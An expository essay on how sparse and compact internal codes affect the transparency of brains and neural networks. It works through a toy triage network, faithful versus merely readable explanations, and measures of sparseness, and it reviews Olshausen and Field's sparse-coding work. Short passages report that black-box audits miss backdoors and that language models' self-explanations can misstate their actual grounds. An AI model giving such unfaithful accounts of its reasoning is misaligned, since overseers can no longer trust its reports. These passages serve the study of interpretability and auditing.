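# Transparency of sparse internal representations in learned systems

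## What it means for an internal code to be transparent

A learned system gets its abilities from experience or training, whereas an ordinary program gets them from rules that someone wrote. Animal brains and artificial neural networks are both learned systems. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and language models, consist of many simple elements with adjustable connections between them. Developers choose a network's layout, its training data and the procedure that adjusts the connections, but not the values the connections end up with. In that sense, Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem.

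Even if such a system makes very good decisions, someone outside it may want to know which facts a decision rested on and whether changing one of them would have changed the decision. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes what is usually called the black box problem, in which the people concerned cannot understand the reasons for a decision because they cannot understand the system that made it.

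A unit is one element of the system, such as a neuron in a brain or an artificial neuron in a network. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the current input, and the activation vector is the list of all units' activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the system represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mix of unit activations that increases when the property is present. A code is the scheme that relates features to activations. A decision is the system's final output.

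A toy case makes these easier to understand. Suppose a hospital trains a small network to sort patients on arrival. The network records whether each patient has a fever, a cough, a rash, low blood pressure, and confusion. It has learned to admit patients who have low blood pressure, or who have both fever and confusion. Cough and rash don't affect the decision. Of the 32 possible combinations of findings, the rule admits 20. An observer of the network doesn't know this rule at first.

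### Transparent to whom, and with what access

Zednik takes his definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations in science. A system is opaque to an agent at a given time when the agent does not know all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik defines an element as a step or momentary state on the way from input to output, and counts it as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the output or another element. Opacity is therefore always relative to an agent.

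Different people also need different elements. In Zednik's main example, a system that rates loan applicants, a bank teller needs to know what kind of value goes into the income field, while an engineer needs to know the variables that mediate between the application and the risk score. Similarly, a hospital patient wants to know which finding led to her admission, and an engineer tracing a fault wants to know which unit is responsible for it.

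Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, separate reasons from explanations. An algorithm's "no" may be a reason why a bank refused a loan, but it explains the refusal no better than "because I said so" explains a rule to a child. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and leaves the hearer able to act in a more informed way. They add that an explanation need only approximate the truth. This is a generous standard, and how loosely it is applied matters, because an explanation can satisfy its hearer and still get the system wrong.

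A code is transparent to an observer to the extent that the observer, with the access it has, can find out what a decision was based on. Access can usefully be divided into four levels.

With *behaviour only*, the observer feeds in inputs and watches what comes out. For the triage network, thirty-two trials give the complete table of decisions, which shows that cough and rash are idle. With thirty findings there would be over a billion patients to try, and real systems have vastly more possible inputs, so auditors must guess which ones are worth trying. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that such testing is unreliable for rare failures and for backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the benefits of behavioural testing, which gives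 concrete evidence about the system under audit and uses a procedure that auditors can reuse on other systems. It treats this grade as the minimum an auditor should get.

Even the complete table doesn't show which intermediate conditions a network computes. One network could compute "fever with confusion" in a single unit and admit a patient if that unit is on or blood pressure is low. Another could compute "low blood pressure or fever" in one unit and "low blood pressure or confusion" in a second, and admit a patient if both are on. The two rules are logically equivalent, so the networks agree on all 32 patients and can't be distinguished by their behaviour. Yet a patient with only a fever turns on the "low blood pressure or fever" unit in the second network but not the "fever with confusion" unit in the first.

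With *self-reports*, the observer can ask the system why it made a decision. Casper and colleagues reasonably do not make this a separate grade, since a report is one more output. I think it deserves one because a report makes a claim about the inside of the system, and that claim can be false even when the decision is right. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes changes of wording that shifted language models' statements, such as "I'm uncertain", while the model's functional state stayed fixed.

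With *activations*, the observer can record what the units do for each input. A neuroscientist with electrodes in a brain has roughly this access, for a small sample of the units. The common label "grey-box access" does not always imply access to activations. Casper and colleagues use it for any limited view of a system's inner workings, activations included, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, without the model's internals.

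An observer with *weights and the ability to intervene* can trace how each activation was computed, set a unit by hand, and see what the network then decides. If the observer holds the fever-with-confusion unit at zero for a feverish, confused patient with normal blood pressure, the network sends her home. This grade is close to what Casper and colleagues call white-box access, which also covers retraining the model. They keep a separate category for training data, documentation and similar material, which an observer might have at any of the four grades, or at none.

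### Readable and faithful explanations

Suppose a hospital's system admits a patient with low blood pressure, a fever and a rash, but no confusion. The rash has no effect on the decision, and neither does the fever, because the system uses fever only when the patient is also confused. The system nevertheless prints "Admitted because fever and rash suggest infection." Any doctor could read that explanation, and some would accept it.

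An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, and faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a similar distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

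A recent method produces readable descriptions of a language model's activations but does not guarantee that they are faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one adapted copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a short English description, and another turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. The reconstructed vectors capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals, but some descriptions contain fabricated details. For example, a description may claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it does not.

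Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the test itself. Take the description "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The words before the comma may be enough to identify the vector. If we replace the rest with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new wording moves the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether the claim is true. The example is invented and idealised, and they grant that words about a state's role can move the reconstruction too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they checked the findings in their case studies by other means. Even so, a description can identify a state without correctly saying what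 it does.

In the opposite case, a description is complete but unreadable. A printout of every weight and activation behind a single decision of a large language model would omit nothing, but nobody could read it. The same printout for the triage network would fit on a card.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that people often find a language model's account of itself persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system,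 even though every highlight would misstate what the model relied on.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a better test, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The invented infection story fails this test because it wrongly suggests that clearing up the rash might change the decision. But the two equivalent triage networks show the test's limit, since an account of either one predicts the other's decisions perfectly while getting its intermediate steps wrong. Every test of faithfulness is an indirect measure of something nobody observes directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected a yes-or-no answer. They reason that an explanation shorter than the computation must lose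 something, so the sensible question is whether it is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input.

### Four reasons why a code can be opaque

A reader cannot recover information from a code that has discarded it. If the triage network reduces its findings to two units, one for low blood pressure and one for fever with confusion, these are enough to make the decision, but both are inactive for 12 of the 32 possible patients. Some of those 12 have a fever, some are confused, and any of them may have a cough, but a reader of the two units cannot tell them apart. Reducing the code to a single admit-or-not unit also removes the reason for an admission. An observer can recover that reason by rerunning the case with the patient's chart and the network's weights, but not from the activation alone.

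**The dictionary is unknown.** Here everything is still present, in a form that the observer cannot decode. Leave cough and rash aside and let three units hold sums of the other findings:

| Patient | Unit A: fever + low blood pressure | Unit B: low blood pressure + confusion | Unit C: fever + confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and confusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low blood pressure only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
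| Fever only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding A to C, subtracting B and halving the result gives the value for fever, which is 1 for the patients who have it and 0 for the one who does not. Similar calculations recover the other two findings. These calculations rely on a dictionary, a list of directions whose weighted sums make up the activation vectors. In this dictionary, fever is the direction (1, 0, 1). An observer without the dictionary sees unit A respond to two unrelated things and may conclude that the unit makes no sense. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that such units, called polysemantic, occur in both brains and artificial networks. It adds that larger parts of a network, such as the attention heads that move information between words in a language model, are no easier to interpret individually. Interpretation is harder still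 with superposition, where a system stores more features than it has units.

**The code may match no human concept.** Perhaps the network computes a score, with two points for low blood pressure and one each for fever and confusion, and admits at two points or more. This gives exactly the right decisions. But a score of two covers both the patient with low blood pressure alone and the patient who is feverish and confused, and no clinical term names what those two share. One can write down the formula for three findings, but a formula for thousands would be no help. Sharkey and colleagues describe a real instance in which a small network learned to add numbers on a clock face, where the count wraps round, by using Fourier transforms, which turn the numbers into waves. Most people would add and carry. Researchers did come to understand the network's method, which is mildly encouraging, but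 the fact that they understood it only in retrospect is a warning.

**The system cannot report the code.** Suppose the triage network has a part that writes a sentence for the chart, and this part can read the five findings but not the units that determine admission. For a patient with low blood pressure, fever and confusion, it might write "admitted for fever and confusion", even though low blood pressure alone would have been enough. An engineer with the weights may understand those units fully, but the part that writes the explanation has no access to them, so people who rely on the system's explanations don't either.

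*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that language models have a small set of internal representations that they can put into words and reason with, alongside much more processing that they cannot report. When these representations were suppressed, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The boundary between what the model can and cannot report is blurry, partly because the paper's method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary.

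### Two opposed claims about sparse codes

Many internal codes are sparse or compact. A sparse code has only a small share of its units active for any one input, and a compact code uses few units in total. According to one thesis, the same sparsity or compactness that makes a decision easier to compute also removes or scrambles the information that an observer, or the system itself, would need to identify what the decision was based on. The triage score illustrates this by replacing five labelled findings with one number, which no longer shows whether low blood pressure or fever with confusion brought the patient in.

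The rival thesis is that sparse codes are the easiest to read, because few features are active at once. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) offers some support. It describes an image classifier whose last layer was made sparse, so that each class depended on few of the network's internal features. People saw pictures of five such features for an undisclosed class, with the weight of each, and guessed which class the network would predict. They were right about 63 percent of the time. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) complicates this thesis by showing that a single decision often depends on one to three factors even when the model as a whole is not sparse.

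In the image classifier, "sparse" describes the connections into the decision, but in the 2024 work it describes the list of input factors that explains one case. Neither use refers to how many units are active at a time.

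## Sparse, compact and efficient codes

In the study of neural codes, sparseness describes how active the units are. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines it for binary units as the fraction that are on, averaged over all the items the code represents, so a lower number means a sparser code. The fraction never needs to exceed one half, because swapping on and off in every unit of a code above that level lowers the fraction without losing information.

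### Local, dense and sparse codes

A local code gives each item its own unit. The triage network would need 32 units, one for each combination of findings, and only one would be on for any patient. Foldiak and Endres see three advantages: the code is easy to decode, a network can attach a response to an item in one learning trial, and memories of different items do not interfere with each other. But N units can represent only N items, and nothing learned about one item carries over to another. A network that learns to isolate patients with a fever and a rash learns nothing about patients with a fever, a rash and a cough, because they have a different unit.

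A dense distributed code represents each item by a pattern across all the units, with about half of them on. N units have 2^N patterns, so five units are enough for the 32 patients, most simply with one unit per finding. Dense patterns do not combine well, though. Switching on the patterns for a patient with only a fever and a patient with only a cough at the same time gives the pattern for one patient with both. A neuron that reads the code may also have to take every unit into account, which a single neuron cannot do for populations larger than a few thousand.

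In a sparse distributed code, each item switches on a small set of units, and these sets overlap, so each unit helps represent many items. With 1,000 units and 20 on at a time, there are about 3.4 × 10^41 possible patterns, so a pattern can carry about 138 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number).

| Code | Units | On at a time | Bits | Bits per active unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1,000 | 1 | about 10 | about 10 |
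| Sparse distributed | 1,000 | 20 | about 138 | about 6.9 |
| Dense distributed | 138 | about 69 | 138 | about 2 |

The local code, with only one unit active, carries the most information per active unit, but it would need 3.4 × 10^41 units to carry 138 bits. All these figures are upper limits, which a code reaches only if it uses its patterns equally often.

### Compact codes and sparse codes

Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted two strategies for the early stages of vision. A compact code represents the input with fewer units while minimizing the squared error. The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the inputs vary most and keeps only the first few. If fever and confusion nearly always occurred together, a compact triage code would use one unit for both and occasionally be wrong. In a sparse distributed code,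 each unit is as likely as any other to respond at some point over the whole range of inputs, but unlikely to respond to any particular one. This code does not reduce the number of dimensions. Field argued that sparse coding, unlike compact coding, could account for how cells in the mammalian visual pathway respond.

Both strategies exploit redundancy, the capacity a channel wastes when its messages are partly predictable. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) suggested that the senses reduce redundancy by recoding their messages reversibly, which would save capacity without discarding anything. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew half of this idea, the expectation that the code would use few neurons. The two human optic nerves together contain just over 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone probably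 has about a billion neurons, so the capacity of the code seems to grow between the eyes and the cortex.

He still defended keeping the number of *active* neurons small, but for a new reason. Such a code preserves the redundancy and makes it easy to see, in the form of units that are on much less than half the time. How often a unit is on then shows how common its feature is. Field had similarly said that the redundancy of the input becomes redundancy in the cells' firing.

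The phrase "compact and sparse" can therefore conflate two opposed designs. A designer can carry 138 bits with 138 units, half of them active, or with 1,000 units, nearly all of them inactive. A code can be both compact and sparse only by carrying less information. With 138 units and 3 of them active, the limit falls to about 19 bits. Such a code may have discarded the grounds for a decision, while a code that is only compact or only sparse may keep them all and just need a dictionary to interpret them.

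### Measuring sparseness

Real activations are seldom binary. The crudest measure of sparsity counts the nonzero entries of the activation vector, which works well when inactive units are exactly zero but badly when they have small nonzero values.

The Treves-Rolls measure is the square of the mean activation divided by the mean of the squared activations. If k of N units are equally active and the rest are silent, it equals k/N, the fraction of active units. It also handles graded activity, and equals 0.5 when activations follow an exponential distribution. Low values mean a sparse code, which regularly confuses people because the measure is often called "sparseness".

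Field proposed kurtosis, which describes the shape of the distribution of activations, as the signature of a sparse code. It is the average fourth power of the activations' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a score of zero. A high value means that most activations are bunched together while a few lie far away.

The measures can disagree even for ten units:

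| Activations of ten units | Non-zero entries | Treves-Rolls | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 5, nine at 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 5.11 |
| Two at 5, eight at 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Two at 5, eight at 0.1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Two at 5, eight at 4 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Faint background activity raises the count of active units from 2 to 10 but barely changes the Treves-Rolls value. Kurtosis does not depend on the background level, so it is the same for a code with eight silent units as for one with those eight units at 4, even though the second code is not sparse. Foldiak and Endres doubt that kurtosis is a sensible measure for real neurons, since firing rates cannot be negative and researchers have studied it only on model neurons that can respond negatively.

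The choice of what to average over also matters. Population sparseness is measured across all units for one input, and lifetime sparseness is measured across many inputs for one unit. If 1,000 units all switch on together for one input in fifty and are otherwise silent, each unit is highly selective, with a lifetime Treves-Rolls value of 0.02. But whenever any unit is on, they all are, so the population value is 1. The average fraction of active units is 2 percent whether one averages over units or inputs first, so it does not reveal this difference. A report that a neuron "responds sparsely" is therefore weak evidence about how many of its neighbours are responding at the same moment.

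### What each design saves

People who call a code efficient may mean that it uses little energy, needs few units, supports many memories, or leaves little work for the next stage. A code that is efficient in one of these senses need not be efficient in the others.

**Energy.** Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and after each one they must spend energy on pumping ions back across their membranes. A silent neuron costs something too, because it has to maintain its resting voltage. As Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, pointed out, the relative cost of spikes and silence determines how many neurons should be active at once. Suppose a code must distinguish 120 conditions, that keeping a unit alive costs 1, and that activating it costs an extra 1, 10 or 100:

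| Code for 120 conditions | Total if activity costs 1 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 120 units on | 121 | 130 | 220 |
| 2 of 16 units on | 18 | 36 | 216 |
| 3 of 10 units on | 13 | 40 | 310 |
| About half of 7 units on | 10.5 | 42 | 357 |

When activity takes little energy, the dense code is the most efficient because it has the fewest units to maintain. As activity takes more energy, the code with 2 of 16 units active becomes the most efficient, and above an energy value of 104 the local code is more efficient still. The energy argument for sparseness therefore depends on how much energy a spike actually uses.

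*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how much energy neural signaling uses in rodents and predicted codes with at most 15 percent of neurons active at the same time. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) scaled these figures up to the larger neurons of the human cortex and estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. The energy left after the cells' fixed needs would support an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal is 10 spikes within 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for about 1 in every 312 neurons to be sending one at any moment, provided all the others are silent.

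Lennie also used Levy and Baxter's analysis to calculate the most energy-efficient share of active neurons for representing a stimulus, which was about 3 percent. That figure applies within a group of neurons, while the 1 in 312 is the share that the energy supply can support across the whole cortex. Together, they imply that less than a tenth of the cortex could be working at the 3 percent level at any moment.

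When Lennie set the uncertain values in his budget to minimise the estimated energy per spike, the sustainable rate rose to 0.94 per second, nearly six times his best estimate but still very low. A later correction also raises the limit. The early budgets had assumed, from work on the squid giant axon, that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used newer measurements from mammalian neurons, where the factor is about 1.24, and cut the estimated share of signalling energy used by the spikes themselves from 47 to 21 percent. Applied to Lennie's budget, the new factor would lower the total energy per spike by roughly a quarter, which would still not allow dense activity. All these figures are calculated from cell sizes and ion flows, so they estimate how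 active a brain's energy supply would let its neurons be, not how active they are. They also have no direct bearing on artificial networks, where computing an activation of zero usually takes as much energy as computing any other, unless the hardware or software skips it.

A dense, compact code is designed to use fewer units than a sparse one. Barlow's figures suggest that the cortex does not need to save units in this way. An artificial network may have a greater need to save them, and superposition is one way to do so.

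An associative memory is a network that, given one pattern, produces another that it has learned to link with it. It stores all the links in the same connections, so patterns that share active units interfere. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, calculated how this limits storage when a fraction *a* of the input units is active in each pattern. In the simplest network, units respond in proportion to their input and connections can only grow stronger. Interference is then zero only if the patterns don't overlap, which limits the network to 1/*a* patterns, or 2 when half the units are active and 50 when 2 percent are. If the units have a threshold, so that weak interference has no effect, the number of patterns can grow as 1/*a*², in which case reducing the active fraction from half to 2 percent multiplies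 it by 625.

However, the advantage depends on how the network learns. Rolls and Treves found that sparseness brings no gain in storage in one case, when proportional units are combined with a learning rule that weakens a connection whenever its input is below average. They also give reasons to stop well short of a local code. A memory that spreads each pattern over many units can respond appropriately to a pattern close to one it has learned, and it still works after losing a few units.

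Barlow's retrospective adds a related problem, that dense codes make counting hard. To learn that rashes have become more common this month, a system has to track how often each kind of patient appears. In a dense code, generally no unit is on for only one kind of patient, so every count includes patients of other kinds. One can correct for the average error but not for the added scatter. In the simpler of two models that Barlow describes, reliable counts of R different states require about R units, although log₂ R would be enough to tell the states apart. For 1,000 kinds of patient, that is about 1,000 units instead of 10.

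The simplest way to read out a code is with a single unit that computes a weighted sum of the activations and switches on when the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose this unit must flag patients who have either fever or confusion but not both, and the code has one unit for each symptom. The threshold must be above zero so that patients with neither symptom are not flagged, and each weight must reach the threshold on its own. But then the two weights together also reach it, so no choice of weights can flag patients with one symptom without also flagging those with both. A local code with four units, one per combination, makes the task trivial. The readout unit can use a threshold of 1, with a weight of 1 for each of the two units that represent a single symptom and 0 for the others.

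Sparse codes get part of this benefit without needing a unit for every combination. A single weighted sum can compute more of the possible rules, which makes learning simpler and faster, as Foldiak and Endres explain. Sparse codes are thus a compromise. They need more units than compact codes, but they improve memory and readout, and they also save energy where activity uses a lot of it.

### What a later stage can read and what a person can

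A code that is easy for the next stage to decode may still be hard for a person to understand, because the next stage decodes it using weights that training has fitted to the code, and a person starts without that information.

Suppose we assign each of 500 types of patient a random pattern with 20 of 1,000 units on. These patterns are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For any admission rule, some set of weights then reproduces it exactly. The readout is as simple as it could be, but each unit is on for about ten types of patient with nothing in common, so sparseness has not given the units a meaning.

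A code is easier for a person to understand if it has what Foldiak and Endres call explicitness, meaning that it assigns different parts of the pattern to different aspects of the item. In their example, an animal deciding whether to run needs the part that represents a tiger and can ignore the part that represents the colour of the leaves. They argue that sparse coding often helps to find such parts because a scene with millions of pixels has relatively few causes. They add that similar patterns represent similar things only under an interpretation of the code, which the code itself does not contain. A person has to supply that interpretation from knowledge of the world, although the next stage of processing does not need it.

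A less sparse code can also be just as easy to read out. In the earlier triage example, each of three mixed units held the sum of two findings. A patient with only low blood pressure switches on two of these units, but only one of three in a code with a unit per finding. The mixed code is less sparse and looks more muddled, but a weighted sum can read both codes equally well, because any weights that work on one have a counterpart that works on the other. Foldiak and Endres therefore consider an alternative definition, under which a code is as sparse as the sparsest version that any reversible linear mixing of its units can produce. By that definition, the mixed code is at least as sparse as the code with a unit per finding, and the choice of axes would have misled an observer who judged it unit by unit.

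Easy readout does help a human observer. If a weighted sum of the activations can recover whether a patient has a fever, an observer can find suitable weights by recording the network's activations for patients known to have or not have one. But the observer has to think of fever first, and finding it would not show that the network uses it. Cough may be just as easy to read out, even though it plays no part in the triage network's decisions.

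## Sparse coding in the brain

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published an algorithm in 1996 that learns its own dictionary of features. They trained it on photographs without telling it to look for edges, and it learned a dictionary made mostly of edges. Cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond most strongly to much the same patterns.

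### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treat a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + … + noise

Here I is the brightness of every pixel in the patch. Each φ is a dictionary entry, which is itself a small picture, and each coefficient a is the amount of that entry in this patch. The dictionary is the same for all patches, while the coefficients change from one to the next. The algorithm tries to minimise a cost with two parts:

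E = (sum over pixels of the squared error) + λ × (sum over coefficients of S(a))

The first part is large when the weighted sum reproduces the patch badly. The second part, the sparseness penalty, is large when activity is spread across many coefficients, and λ sets its weight. One choice for S(a) is log(1 + a²). S is then 1.61 for a single coefficient of 2, but totals 2.77 for four coefficients of 1, whose squares also add up to 4. Olshausen and Field got similar results with the absolute value of a.

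*Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) also gives the cost a probabilistic meaning. If the noise is Gaussian and each coefficient comes independently from a distribution with a peak at zero and long tails, minimising E gives the most probable coefficients for the patch. The right λ grows with the variance of the noise, so the assumption that most patterns are absent should get more weight when the image is noisier. The full calculation would average over every set of coefficients that could have produced the patch. This is intractable, so the algorithm uses only the most probable set. Olshausen defends this shortcut for low noise. He also concedes that natural images may have no linear code with truly independent coefficients.

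Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm finds the coefficients for one patch while keeping the dictionary fixed. A coefficient rises if its entry matches the patch and falls if other active entries account for the same pixels. The penalty also pulls it towards zero. Because the coefficients depend on one another, the algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until the objective function changes by less than 1 percent.

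In the second step, the algorithm holds the coefficients fixed and changes the dictionary. For each entry, it multiplies the remaining error in each patch by the entry's coefficient, averages the result over many patches, and adds a small part of that average to the entry. If the reconstruction tends to be too dark in one corner when an entry has a positive coefficient, the entry becomes brighter in that corner. The algorithm must also control the size of the entries. Otherwise it could double every entry and halve every coefficient, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

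Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the images so that coarse detail would not dominate the error. The dictionary had 192 entries, which started as random patterns and settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all became small striped or edge-like patterns, each with its own position, angle and scale. Principal component analysis, the usual way to build a compact code, instead gives patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of which do not resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell.

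The match with V1 was good but not exact. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the simple cells of V1, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. The patterns responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves for the cells.

Two checks make the result more convincing. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 7 with random dictionary entries, because the penalty makes the coefficients of any dictionary fairly sparse, and learning raised it to 20. Olshausen and Field also built artificial images from known patterns, some of them overlapping, and the algorithm recovered the patterns, so it can find the right dictionary when one exists. This second check can't be done on real photographs, because their true patterns are unknown.

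### How a circuit could find the coefficients

The first learning step resembles what a circuit of neurons could do through inhibition. Olshausen and Field's equations already contain a term that makes active entries suppress the entries they overlap with. The locally competitive algorithm, associated with the engineer Christopher Rozell and covered in his lecture *Dimensionality reduction as a model of efficient coding in sensory systems*, adds a threshold that silences the losing units completely.

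The circuit's input can come from the three mixed triage units described earlier, each the sum of two findings. The dictionary has an entry for each finding, such as (1, 0, 1) for fever. Each entry is scaled to length one and has its own unit in the circuit.

A unit has an internal level, which rises with the match between its entry and the input. If the level exceeds a threshold, here 0.1, the unit sends out the excess. It also inhibits every other unit by its output times the overlap of their entries, which is 0.5 for any two findings. For a patient with only a fever, with the input also scaled to length one, the circuit settles like this:

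| Unit | Match with input | Inhibition received | Internal level | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Confusion | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |

At first all three levels rise past the threshold. The fever unit rises fastest, and its inhibition pushes the other two back below it. These outputs are also the coefficients that minimise the cost E when S is the absolute value and λ is 0.2. The fever unit's output is 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty slightly shrinks every active coefficient.

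Competition becomes more important in an overcomplete dictionary, which has more entries than the input has dimensions, because many sets of coefficients then reproduce the same input exactly. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, note that the penalty keeps only the entries needed to represent the input, so a unit's response no longer depends in a simple way on how well its entry matches the input. They suggest that this could explain why the responses of real simple cells differ slightly from a weighted sum of the image.

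This makes a sparse code harder to read than it looks. If the triage dictionary has a fourth entry for fever and confusion together, the circuit can describe a patient with both findings using either the two original entries or the new one alone. Without any scaling of the input, the two original coefficients add up to 2.83 and the single one is 2.45, so the single entry has the lower penalty. The fever unit is then silent even though the patient has a fever. The code as a whole still carries that information, but an observer who watches only the fever unit will miss it.

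It is harder to explain how a brain could carry out the learning step. The change to one connection depends on the leftover error, which depends on the values of all the active units, so that error would have to reach the synapse somehow. Olshausen and Field nevertheless describe both steps as having a local network implementation.

The original model also matched V1 less well once researchers looked at the whole range of cells. Rozell's lecture reproduces work by Rehn and Sommer (2007), who compared 302 units from the model with 146 cells from monkey V1. The model had no counterpart to a cluster of cells with symmetric profiles. Rehn and Sommer's own version, which forces most coefficients to be exactly zero, produced such units, although it somewhat exaggerated the clustering. So a particular kind of sparseness, rather than sparseness in general, predicted the cells' shapes, and Rehn and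 Sommer arrived at it while trying to explain the mismatch.

The same caution applies to hearing. Smith and Lewicki (2006), whose results Rozell also shows, learned a dictionary of short sounds that could rebuild a piece of the word "canteen", about 400 samples long, from 60 events. The dictionary closely resembled the filters of nerve fibres in a cat's ear. They trained it on animal calls and environmental noises, but to get a good match they had to separate brief noises, such as cracking twigs, from continuous ones, such as rain, and adjust the mixture. That is reasonable, since nobody knows which sounds shaped the cat's ear, but it means they partly fitted the agreement rather than predicting it.

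Rozell lists two further problems for the view that V1 cells are simple edge filters. It explains less than 5 percent of the variation in a cell's response on a single trial, and only about 5 percent of the excitatory synapses in the cortex's main input layer come from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye. Most come from other cortical cells. These connections could support a lot of competition between units, but their number doesn't show that they have the strengths sparse coding requires.

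### Barlow's neuron doctrine

An edge filter's activity reveals little about what an animal sees, but Horace Barlow proposed that the activity of cells further along the visual pathway reveals much more. In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow (1972) set out five "dogmas", a word he chose knowing they were speculative. Three are most relevant here. First, the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Second, perception corresponds to the activity of a few cells among a very large number, each representing something about as complex as what a word represents. Third, a high firing rate in such a cell indicates high certainty that its pattern is present.

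If this is right, a brain is transparent to an observer who can record from enough cells and knows what each one represents. The observer could list the active high-level cells to learn what the animal perceives, and treat their firing rates as degrees of confidence. The triage network would have a cell for "feverish and confused", and its firing rate would give the probability that the patient fits that description.

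David Marr, who founded much of the computational study of vision, objected to another of the dogmas. Barlow's fuller wording was that describing how single cells respond to and influence one another is enough to understand the nervous system. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* quotes Marr agreeing that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do. But Marr thought the dogma left out the theory of what the system computes and why. Even knowing exactly what every unit in the triage network represents would not explain why a hospital should admit feverish, confused patients.

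Barlow had once thought that most cells in V1 might hardly ever fire, but in 2001 he acknowledged that recordings from unanaesthetised animals had raised the estimated rates. He found no convincing evidence for a large reserve of silent cells, though he did not rule it out. The energy budgets described earlier, however, suggest very low average rates. Recordings are likely to overestimate cortical activity, because electrodes detect cells by their spikes and easily miss those that rarely fire.

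### Sparse responses in visual cortex

In *Sparse coding and decorrelation in primary visual cortex during natural vision* (2000), William Vinje and Jack Gallant tested the idea by recording from V1 cells in awake macaques. They showed the animals films that imitated what a cell would receive as a monkey's eyes moved around a photograph. Some films covered only the cell's receptive field, the area where a stimulus alone can make the cell fire, and others were up to four times as wide.

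Their measure of sparseness runs from 0, for a cell that responds equally to every frame, to 1, for a cell that responds to only one. The average rose from about 0.4 with the smallest films to about 0.6 with the largest. Pairs of cells also responded less similarly. Stimulating the area around the receptive field thus made the cells more selective, as competition between overlapping units would.

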